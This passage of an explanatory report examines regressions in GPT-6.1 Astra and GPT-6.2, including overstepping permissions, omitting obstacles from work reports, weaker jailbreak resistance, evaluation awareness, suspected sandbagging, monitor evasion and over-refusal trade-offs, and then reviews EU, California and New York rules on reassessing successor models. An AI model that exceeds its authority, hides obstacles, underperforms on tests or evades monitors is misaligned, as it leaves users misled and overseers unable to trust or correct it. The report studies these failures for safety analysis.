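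Testers could measure the effect directly by running both versions in the same scenario at several levels of realism, correcting the inaccuracies that Astra noticed, and reporting violations separately for runs with and without signs of test awareness. If Astra's lead in OpenAI's tests shrank as the scenarios became more convincing, part of that lead came from recognising tests. Test recognition would also explain part of the apparent regression if Astra's attack rate in AISI's simulation fell towards GPT-5.6 Sol's as realism increased.

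## GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra: regressions found before release

On 28 September 2026, the day AISI reported on GPT-6 Astra's unrequested attacks, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release that model's planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model fell short in staying within what users had authorised and in telling them truthfully what it had done. Seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, although it had found regressions in those models too. OpenAI's own tests found these regressions before the public used the models, which had not happened with GPT-4o's flattery in 2025.

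### What OpenAI confirmed about GPT-6.1 Astra

Almost everything public about GPT-6.1 Astra comes from a statement by Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, and from the Wall Street Journal report that broke the news. In the statement, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain measures the model against a "bar" for release. The comparison with its predecessor comes mainly from the Journal report. The table is based on three summaries of that report: Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* and Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

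| | OpenAI's statement | Wall Street Journal's report |
|---|---|---|
| Staying within scope | Below the bar | Sometimes carried on without asking permission, or used outside tools when this was unsafe |
| Reporting its work | Below the bar | More deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done |
| Persistence | Less "laziness" than earlier models | Less "laziness" |
| Test results | None | Worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the Journal didn't name |
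| Planned release | Not mentioned | October 2026 |

OpenAI gave no scores, so outsiders can't tell whether the model overstepped slightly more often than GPT-6 Astra or several times as often. OpenAI also didn't say whether it would keep testing the model internally, according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. A list from late October or later of recent system cards on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page includes one for GPT-6.1 Terra but none for GPT-6.1 Astra.

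The announcement came three days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent in training had bypassed its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. That agent was a different model, as Mint points out, so the incident isn't evidence about GPT-6.1 Astra. It may still have made OpenAI more cautious about releasing an agent that oversteps its limits.

### Why persistence and permission conflict

Jain said OpenAI has to find the right line between keeping a model within scope and "avoiding laziness", where laziness means giving up when a task becomes difficult. The two goals conflict when something blocks the task. Suppose a user asks an agent to update a sales report, but the agent's database login has expired. The agent could stop and ask for a new login, look for a recent copy of the data in a folder it is allowed to read, or use a colleague's password that it finds in a settings file. Training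 that rewards finished reports will reward using the copy and using the colleague's password equally, unless the grader checks how the agent got the data.

Suppose 1,000 tasks run into an obstacle, and 600 of them have a permitted way round it. In the other 400, the agent can finish only by doing something it isn't permitted to do. The figures are invented, and the example assumes that an agent always finishes if it keeps going.

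| How the model behaves | Finished within scope | Oversteps |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps going in 50% of all blocked tasks | 300 | 200 |
| Keeps going in 90% of all blocked tasks | 540 | 360 |
| Keeps going in 90% where permitted, 10% where not | 540 | 40 |

The change from the first row to the second shows the trade-off Jain describes. The model finishes more of the work and oversteps more, because it is more persistent but no better at recognising what it is allowed to do. A model that behaves as in the third row does better than the second without giving up any legitimate work. The trade-off therefore exists at a given level of judgement, but better judgement would ease it.

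Such judgement is hard to train because users leave most limits unstated. Few people would think to tell an agent not to borrow a colleague's password, for example. GPT-6 Astra seemed better than its predecessor at obeying stated limits but worse at inferring unstated ones, and persistence would make that weakness more harmful.

GPT-6.1 Astra's two reported regressions compound each other. A user notices an unfinished report at once but may never learn about the password if the agent's summary omits it. As with refusals and classifiers, the two rates multiply, so an agent that oversteps twice as often and hides twice the share of those cases produces four times as many hidden violations.

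OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of the regression and keep refining the underlying model, according to Digital Trends. GPT-6.2 Astra may have come from that work, or OpenAI could have started again from an earlier version.

### GPT-6.2 and its weaker resistance to jailbreaks

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the new Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. According to the news site Infobae, it was also better at hacking, running code of its own choosing in 53.5% of attempts to exploit recently disclosed flaws in Chrome and its V8 engine, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

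OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared the same day. According to its overview, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in a review on his blog, OpenAI found that both models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, particularly those of agents at work. But it also found "regressions in jailbreak resistance", and responded by adjusting both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests.

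Infobae reports that the weaker resistance to jailbreaks appeared in early tests, before that adjustment, but does not say how large the drop was. Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for reporting the loss plainly and calls it "partly mitigated", so the released models had probably not recovered all of GPT-6 Astra's resistance. They may still be much harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, because GPT-6 Astra had improved so much on that model.

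### Whether a stricter boundary restores robustness

A refusal boundary works like a threshold on how dangerous a request looks to the model, and a jailbreak makes a harmful request look safer than it is. If a new version is easier to fool, it will answer more disguised requests. The developer can train the model to recognize disguised requests, and can also lower the threshold so that the model refuses requests that look only mildly suspicious. Lowering the threshold stops more attacks but also blocks some legitimate work.

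| Invented example | Disguised attacks refused | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Predecessor | 95% | 4% |
| New version, same boundary | 85% | 4% |
| New version, stricter boundary | 95% | 13% |
| New version, retrained to see through disguises | 95% | 4% |

The 13% comes from d′ ("d-prime"), a measure that psychologists use for how well someone tells two kinds of signal apart:

d′ = z(share of attacks refused) − z(share of legitimate requests refused)

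The function *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(95%) is about 1.64 and z(4%) is about −1.75. The predecessor's d′ is 3.4 and the new version's is 2.8. Moving the boundary doesn't change d′, so by moving the boundary alone, the new version can refuse 95% of attacks only if it also refuses about 13% of legitimate requests. Retraining can raise d′. A developer that publishes only the share of attacks refused would report 95% for either repair.

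The same calculation can change how a real result looks. When SecureBio sent both models biology requests, GPT-6 Astra refused more of the harmful ones than GPT-5.6 Sol did, but also more of the harmless ones. Its d′ was about 2.6, compared with 2.7 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On those requests Astra seems to have been stricter without being better at telling the two kinds apart. (This is a rough estimate, because GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 1% of the harmless requests, which may be very few.)

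OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-6.2's stricter limits hinder some legitimate research into vulnerabilities and that both models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra on permitted cybersecurity tasks. Lack of skill probably doesn't explain this, because GPT-6.2 Astra is better at hacking than GPT-6 Astra. More likely, the model now refuses, or its safeguards block, work that its predecessor would have done.

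The jailbreak repair may account for only part of that loss of usefulness. Infobae attributes the stricter default limits to the models' skill at finding and exploiting flaws, so OpenAI might have tightened cyber refusals even if jailbreak resistance had held steady. Both changes make the model refuse more, and a single usefulness score can't separate their effects.

Moving the boundary between allowed and refused cyber requests improves either resistance to jailbreaks or usefulness for permitted work, and worsens the other. If the released model is worse than GPT-6 Astra on both, a stricter boundary can't be the whole explanation. It would mean that the model had become worse at telling attackers from defenders, or that other safeguards were blocking legitimate work without stopping the jailbreaks.

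A stricter boundary also does little against the strongest jailbreaks. It mainly blocks attacks that only just succeeded before. If a jailbreak makes a request for an exploit look like a homework question, the developer would have to make the model refuse homework questions to stop it. Only a new search for jailbreaks would show how many of the stronger ones still work.

Security professionals can apply for fewer refusals through Daybreak, OpenAI's trusted-access programme. But at launch, OpenAI planned to reduce refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra only for Daybreak Red, a smaller group with separate approval. Other defenders therefore had to accept the stricter limits or keep using an older model. OpenAI says it will work to bring the new models to the wider programme.

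### Obstacles missing from the work report

OpenAI also found that both GPT-6.2 models "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra. The card has a section called "Blocker Deception", where a blocker is something that stops a task from going to plan.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a card from 7 October, already lists this test among those for deceiving users. 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese summary of that card, describes what appears to be the same test, which checks whether the model's final answer discloses an obstacle it ran into during a coding task. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna left out the obstacle much less often than their GPT-5.6 counterparts. In a related test with a broken search tool, both also improved by a statistically significant amount at their highest reasoning setting. OpenAI reported these improvements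 about six weeks before it reported a regression in this kind of honesty.

A model can fail such a test without writing anything false. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a payment program and check the fix. The agent writes the fix and some new tests but can't run them because the test server is down. Its final message lists the changes and says it added tests, but doesn't mention that they weren't run. The user will probably assume the tests passed and put the program into service.

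Greater persistence could raise the omission rate even if the model were just as candid in the same situation. An agent that gives up has to explain why the work is unfinished, but one that gets round an obstacle may finish the task and not mention it. Suppose an older and a newer model both omit the obstacle 5% of the time when they give up and 30% of the time when they get round it. If the older model gives up on 60 of 100 blocked tasks, it omits the obstacle in 15 of them (3 + 12). If the newer one gives up on only 20, it omits the obstacle in 25 (1 + 24).

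This is only a possible explanation, and according to Infobae, OpenAI was still investigating the cause when it released the models. OpenAI could test the explanation by calculating the omission rate separately for finished and abandoned tasks. If both rates rose, the model had become less candid. If neither did, users would still learn less than before, and OpenAI would need to teach the model to include workarounds in its reports.

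OpenAI's overview compares both new models with GPT-6 Astra. That is the right baseline for GPT-6.2 Astra, which replaced that model. But GPT-6.2 Sol replaced GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model, so this result doesn't show whether the new Sol is less candid than the old one.

### More evaluation awareness and unexplained drops

GPT-6 Astra often showed signs of recognising tests, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more. This weakens OpenAI's finding that the two models behave similarly on most alignment evaluations. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects evaluations to become more misleading as models improve. Greater test awareness could make them more misleading, because if a model recognises more tests and behaves well in those, an unchanged score means it misbehaves more often in the tests it doesn't recognise.

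The higher omission rate is harder to dismiss. If test awareness makes a model behave better, omissions rose despite it, and the true increase may be larger than measured. Alternatively, the model might not treat leaving out an obstacle as misbehaviour, so test awareness would make little difference.

OpenAI also found that, in at least some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz expects that such monitoring will soon have little value in the cases that matter most. He accepts that, for now, monitors with access to both the reasoning and the actions could still catch some attempts at sabotage or escape.

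He complains about declining scores when discussing a different set of tests, which measure how well the models can help improve AI systems. He writes that, in general, he would like "more curiosity around the places where scores regressed", because OpenAI should have some idea of the reasons. If a model scores lower on a dangerous ability because it recognised the test, the developer will underestimate what it can do and may choose safeguards that are too weak.

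The new Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some of OpenAI's own biology tests, while the outside evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements. Mowshowitz suspects that the model detected that it was being evaluated and underperformed as a result, whether or not it did so deliberately. The disagreement fits his theory, but it would also arise if the evaluators tested different skills. SecureBio found both gains and losses, and two experts thought the model weak at devising threats. OpenAI could test the theory by disguising the tests on which Astra did worse as ordinary research work and checking whether its scores rose.

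Results from outside testers and users were also mixed. The security company Gray Swan found that GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking of the models it tested, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios, compared with 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. This is good evidence that the new Astra rarely cheats in such scenarios, but a model that does a task honestly can still leave an obstacle out of its report.

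Early users were less impressed. 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), a Chinese article on the launch, describes developers complaining of instability, poor communication and more false statements. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, found the model unstable and odd. Poor communication could include failing to mention obstacles, but first impressions can't show how often that happens.

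### Why OpenAI withheld one model and released the other

Both models improved on their predecessor at getting work done, and both lost some honesty in reporting that work. The known differences are these:

| | GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Staying within scope | Fell short | Similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests |
| Reporting to users | Fell short | Omits known obstacles more often |
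| Jailbreak resistance | Nothing reported | Regressed, then partly repaired |
| Repair before release | None announced | Stricter refusal boundary |
| Decision | Withheld | Released |

The decision may partly reflect how easy each problem was to fix. OpenAI could respond to weaker jailbreak resistance by making the model refuse more high-risk requests. Overstepping had no equally simple fix, because it can happen in any task and a model that stopped at every obstacle would not be useful.

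But OpenAI hadn't announced a remedy for the omissions either, and didn't yet know their cause. Dishonest reporting had been one of the two reasons for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI may have considered the loss in GPT-6.2 smaller, or less dangerous in a model that stayed within scope, because it would have fewer violations to hide. That distinction would be sensible, but others could check it only if OpenAI published the size of both losses.

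Commercial pressure may also have been stronger the second time. Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra had left GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's flagship while rivals released new models. On an index of general ability cited by 极客公园, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62, between Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60. Nothing public shows that competition affected the second decision. OpenAI's cancellation of the GPT-6.1 Astra launch in September, a day before its annual developer conference, is evidence that it will sometimes accept a commercial loss.

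A threshold set in advance would make such motives matter less. Jain told reporters that OpenAI has an "extremely high bar" for models it ships to users, but gave no value for it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, sets thresholds for a model's capabilities that determine how strong its safeguards must be. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released that met the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. These thresholds don't limit how often an agent may exceed its permissions or leave an obstacle out of its report.

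OpenAI defends the release partly by pointing to those safeguards, which it calls its strongest yet. It expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and limited access to the more permissive versions of the model. For internal use, it built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them. These measures may well limit the damage from an agent that exceeds its authority. They are less suited to catching ordinary omissions, because a monitor looking for serious misconduct could easily let through a summary that doesn't mention a broken test server.

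Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra also meant that GPT-6.2 was compared with GPT-6 Astra, so a partial recovery from GPT-6.1's losses could not be mistaken for an improvement. OpenAI could show how much of the earlier problem it has fixed by running all three versions on the blocker test and the two evaluations where GPT-6.1 Astra did worse, then publishing the scores.

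## Rules on relying on a predecessor's safety assessment

OpenAI used its own standards to decide to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra and release GPT-6.2 Astra. Some outside rules also apply when a developer replaces a model. The European Union sets detailed conditions for relying on an older model's assessment, while California and New York mostly let developers decide when a changed model needs a new report.

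### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". The European Commission describes these providers as a small number of companies with the most advanced models. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to meet these duties. In the code, the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires every signatory to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

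A developer that signs the Code must carry out a full assessment before it puts a model on the market. Some of its duties shrink if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The developer makes this comparison for each risk separately. An older model can serve as the reference if:

- it was on the market before the chapter's publication, or it has been through the full assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has its report;
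- the developer knows enough about its design, abilities, behaviour and safeguards, which the Code assumes for the developer's own models; and
- there are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

The reference model doesn't have to be the direct predecessor. Models from before July 2025, such as OpenAI's o3, can qualify without a full assessment under the Code. The new model can't be much more capable than its reference model, which limits the effect of this exception.

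Suppose a developer upgrades a chatbot. The new version refuses 96% of harmful biology requests and withstands 95% of jailbreaks, exactly like the old one. But its score on a general science test has risen from 70% to 76%, and its score on solving problems in virology experiments from 35% to 52%. For biological risk, the Code's conditions apply like this:

| Condition | The invented upgrade | Met? |
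|---|---|---|
| The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen | The new version might rescue a failed experiment, which the old one rarely could | Probably not |
| Scores on quick tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk are no higher, within a negligible margin of error | Up 6 and 17 points | No |
| No known difference in abilities, behaviour or safeguards could foreseeably raise the risk materially | Same refusal scores, greater ability | No |

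The Code lets developers disregard minor gains in ability that don't materially raise the risk, but a 17-point gain in virology is not minor. Even if refusal scores stay the same, the risk rises because each person who gets past the safeguards can now do more damage. Suppose 1,000 people seriously seek help with a biological weapon, and 5% of them, or 50 people, get past the safeguards of either version. If the old version's answers solve the attacker's problem one time in ten and the new version's three times in ten, the number of useful answers rises from 5 to 15.

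The gain in general ability could also make the upgrade lose its status for the other three risks, because the Code requires the general tests for each of them. In that case, the developer can't use the exemptions but may still release the model if a full assessment finds the risks acceptable.

### What a developer may skip

If a model qualifies for a given risk, independent outside evaluators don't have to test it for that risk before release. The developer also doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access after release, including access to the version with the fewest safeguards. If the model qualifies, the developer doesn't have to publish a summary of its Model Report, the safety report it sends to the AI Office. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer also doesn't have to update the report every six months.

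The developer must justify the status in the Model Report. If the reference model later loses its own status, the developer has six months to find another reference model or do everything it skipped.

These exemptions are easiest to defend for frequent small updates. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, and Google released Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash in consecutive months. A month-long outside evaluation of each would have finished about when the next version came out. Repeating it for a slightly changed model could also take testers away from a more dangerous one.

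The conditions are weaker on safeguards than on capabilities. A developer has to measure whether the new model is more capable, but for behaviour and safeguards the conditions refer only to "known differences". A company that hasn't tested the new version against jailbreaks won't know of any drop in resistance. Other parts of the Code limit this problem by requiring the developer to carry out its own assessment, including tests of its safeguards under attack. But it needn't repeat parts of the model's previous assessments that are "still appropriate". A company could argue that last year's jailbreak tests are among them, and so again assume that the new version is as resistant as the old one without testing it.

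GPT-6 Luna shows why measuring safeguards matters. It is a cheaper relative of GPT-6 Astra and might well score no higher on the capability tests, yet it was much easier to jailbreak on biology. OpenAI found this difference by running the same prompts on both models. Without that test, Luna could have looked safer simply because it was weaker. OpenAI would have to explain why the difference doesn't materially raise the risk before treating Luna as similarly safe.

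A low capability score can also mislead, because refusals make a model seem to know less than it does. On one set of biology questions, GPT-5.2 Thinking scored lower than earlier OpenAI models because it refused more often. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score was 83.33%, above the 80% that experts reached by consensus, though counting refusals this way probably overstates the model's knowledge. Developers can avoid the problem by running capability tests on a version of the model trained not to refuse.

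The Code seems to prevent the slow decline that medical researchers call biocreep. A similarly safe model has skipped parts of the full assessment, so it probably can't serve as the reference for its successor. Each new version would then have to match a fully assessed model (or one from before July 2025), so small losses couldn't accumulate along a chain of exemptions.

### When an assessment needs updating

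After release, the developer must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety has been materially undermined. The European Commission's examples include further training that materially changes the model, access to new tools, a serious incident or near miss, and new evidence that the earlier tests were inaccurate. If the developer causes the problem by deliberately changing the model, it must finish a new full assessment before customers get the change. Otherwise, it has "a reasonable amount of time".

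For its most capable models, the developer must also send an update at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model's abilities and behaviour haven't changed, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe.

The Code treats a model with changed safeguards as a different version, even if the weights are the same. A change like Anthropic's rewritten biology classifier for Claude Fable 5 could therefore require an update, but only if it materially undermined the earlier case for safety. To find out, the developer would need to measure how many harmful requests the new classifier misses.

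### New and "substantially modified" models in California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize in the report their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

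New York's RAISE Act has almost the same reporting duty (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The state amended the act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

| | EU Code | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| What requires new work | A new model, or a change that materially undermines the case for safety | A new or "substantially modified" frontier model |
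| Who judges whether a change is large enough | The developer, using the Code's criteria | The developer; large ones must publish their method |
| What the developer owes | A full assessment and a report to the AI Office | A public report, with risk assessments summarised by large developers |
| Comparison between versions | Test scores across versions of the model | None required |

Neither state defines "substantially modified". A large developer has to explain in its published safety framework how it decides whether a model qualifies, so two companies could make the same change and only one would have to produce a report. This flexibility has some merit, because lawmakers can't easily foresee which training changes will matter. But it lets a company choose a test based only on capability, which would miss a successor with the same abilities but weaker refusals.

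The two laws also apply only to large models and extreme harms. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, so a developer can't avoid the law by counting only the update's computing. A catastrophic risk means a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. GPT-4o's flattery and GPT-5.2 Instant's lower hate score would almost certainly fall outside the required risk summaries.

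But a developer can't use a predecessor's good results to hide a known decline. Both states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. If a company's tests showed that biology safeguards had weakened, claiming that they worked as well as before could break the law. A company that hadn't tested them would be harder to fault. Under the bill published by the New York State Senate, large developers that make such statements or fail to follow their own frameworks risk penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

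### Triggers in the companies' own frameworks

The frameworks that these laws rely on began as voluntary policies, and some early versions set numerical triggers for new assessments. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better training methods) or after six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 set a goal of evaluating models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

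OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework covered every frontier model the company planned to release. It covered minor updates only if their capabilities rose unexpectedly. It also covered changes in how OpenAI deployed a model if those changes meant the earlier reports no longer reasonably applied.

Most of these triggers respond to greater capability, so they are good at identifying a model that may need stronger safeguards. But a retrained model can lose part of its resistance to jailbreaks without becoming more capable. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's limits on accumulated fine-tuning could catch such a loss, though perhaps months after release. A simpler rule would be to run a short set of safeguard tests after any change to the weights, and a longer set if the short one shows a decline.

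Companies can also change their triggers between one model and the next. California and New York require large developers to review their frameworks every year and to publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

### What GPT-5.2 carried forward

When OpenAI called its approach to mitigation for GPT-5.2 "largely the same" as before, it was describing the design. For some of the conclusions it carried forward, it also made new measurements:

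| Conclusion carried forward | New evidence for GPT-5.2 | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Biology needs the safeguards for "High" capability | Four tests of laboratory knowledge | Good, since OpenAI assumes the higher risk |
| GPT-5's biology safeguards are still adequate | A general jailbreak test, but no new result for the biology safeguards themselves | Weak |
| Hacking ability is below "High" | Three kinds of internal test and one outside evaluation | Good for the Thinking model |
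| Catastrophic scheming is unlikely | An evaluation by Apollo Research | Good for the Thinking model, in the settings tested |

OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.2 could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as if it could. Carrying that classification forward is more cautious than assuming that the old safeguards are still adequate, because GPT-5.2 might be better at biology or produce text that the classifiers recognise less reliably. On one set of laboratory problems, GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 3 percentage points higher than GPT-5.1 Thinking, or about 5 questions out of 156.

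The Thinking model improved on the jailbreak tests, but Instant got worse on requests about illicit activity. Instant's decline shows that a similar approach to mitigation could produce a less robust model. That was a reason to test its biology safeguards again, although the decline doesn't show that they had weakened.

The hacking tests also show that a predecessor isn't always the best reference. In a test on web vulnerabilities, GPT-5.2 Thinking solved 8 percentage points more of the problems than GPT-5.1 Thinking, but 11 points fewer than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model OpenAI had already released. It also failed one simulated network scenario that Codex-Max had passed. If OpenAI had wanted to rely on an earlier assessment of cyber risk, the one for Codex-Max would have been the better choice, but OpenAI would still have had to compare the models' general ability and safeguards.

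### Approving changes in advance

In the US, a medical device manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) along with its device. The plan specifies which software changes the manufacturer may make, how it will test them and what results are acceptable. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again for each one.

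For example, the plan for a program that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs might allow retraining on pictures from new cameras, provided that the updated program still detects at least 87% of diseased eyes and clears at least 90% of healthy ones in a sealed set of 3,000 photographs. A version that detects 86% of diseased eyes would fail, even if the manufacturer had a good explanation. Adding glaucoma detection would fall outside the plan and need a separate review.

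AI developers could adopt the preset limits almost unchanged. Such a limit, like a non-inferiority margin, would have shown whether Gemini 2.5 Flash's extra violations were acceptable by Google's own rule. Classifier updates are especially suitable because the plan could specify the maximum number of harmful requests a new classifier may miss and the minimum number of false alarms it must remove.

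The permitted changes are much harder to define for a language model. Retraining the eye program can change only how it labels eyes, whereas retraining a chatbot on better medical answers could also affect its honesty or its resistance to jailbreaks. A plan would therefore need to require tests of far more than the behaviour the developer meant to change. It could sensibly cover small updates to the same base model, but a new generation would need a full assessment.

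Fixed tests also become outdated faster for chatbots than for eye disease screening, because attackers learn to disguise their requests. A plan for a chatbot should therefore specify both fixed prompts and a search for new jailbreaks on both versions, including the number of attempts, the attackers' tools and the highest acceptable success rate.

Finally, the FDA reviews a plan before the manufacturer may rely on it. Under the EU Code, the AI Office receives the developer's report, but the developer decides whether the risks are acceptable. California and New York require publication but don't approve models. A company could write its own plan under any of these rules, but without outside review it might set limits that its next model was sure to meet.

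### Safety cases that reopen when the evidence changes

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Developers usually write one at a fixed point in time, and the next version of the system can make it outdated. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, link the parts of a safety case to measurements from the system in operation. In their example, they derive safety indicators for an aircraft that taxis by itself, then revise the risk assessment as measurements come in.

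Cârlan and colleagues have proposed dynamic safety cases for advanced AI, in which each claim has indicators and is reopened when they pass a limit. Suppose a developer's main claim is that an untrained person can't get enough help from its chatbot to make a biological weapon. The developer supports this claim with three smaller ones, each with its own indicator. All the figures are invented.

| Supporting claim | Indicator | Reopen if | Old version | New version |
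|---|---|---|---|---|
| The safeguards stop almost all attacks | Success rate in a search of 10,000 attempts | Above 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| The classifier recognises harmful answers | Share it catches of harmful answers by the current version | Below 94% | 96% | 91% |
| Any help that gets through is of little use | Score on laboratory problems | Above 40% | 35% | 38% |

With the new version, the developer has to re-examine the claim about the classifier and the main claim, which depends on it. The chatbot may still be safe, since few attacks succeed even with the weaker classifier. But the developer can no longer use the old argument and has to repair the classifier or find other evidence. The developer also knows to start with the classifier, which is the main advantage over a general instruction to reassess the model.

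The other two indicators have also worsened without reaching their limits. If attacks succeed a third more often and each success gives better help, the total risk may have grown too much even though neither change is large enough to reopen a claim. The main claim therefore needs its own indicator, such as an estimate of how many attackers would get useful help. The limits should also stay where they were when the developer first accepted the claim. If they move with each release, the case can weaken gradually without the developer ever reopening a claim.

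The EU Code already contains a simple form of this idea. It requires a developer to list in its Model Report the foreseeable conditions under which its case for safety would no longer hold, and to update the report if one of them occurs. A condition such as a score above 40% on a named test would be easier to check than a vague one such as "the model becomes much more capable".

The most serious objection to dynamic safety cases is that indicators miss whatever nobody thought to measure. For example, no indicator would have changed in response to GPT-4o's flattery. If every indicator stayed the same, the developer could even become overconfident by taking this as proof that the whole case still held. Evaluation awareness can also leave an indicator unchanged while behaviour in real use gets worse.

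More indicators reduce this risk but can't remove it. Some triggers don't depend on predicting the fault, such as user complaints, reports from outside testers, a new base model or the passage of time. The EU Code's six-monthly update and its requirement for open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour are both triggers of this kind. But for models that count as similarly safe for every identified risk, the Code drops both the six-monthly update and the outside evaluations most likely to find something the developer had missed. For those models, a brief outside test at fixed intervals would cost far less than a full assessment and wouldn't depend on the developer's list of what might go wrong.
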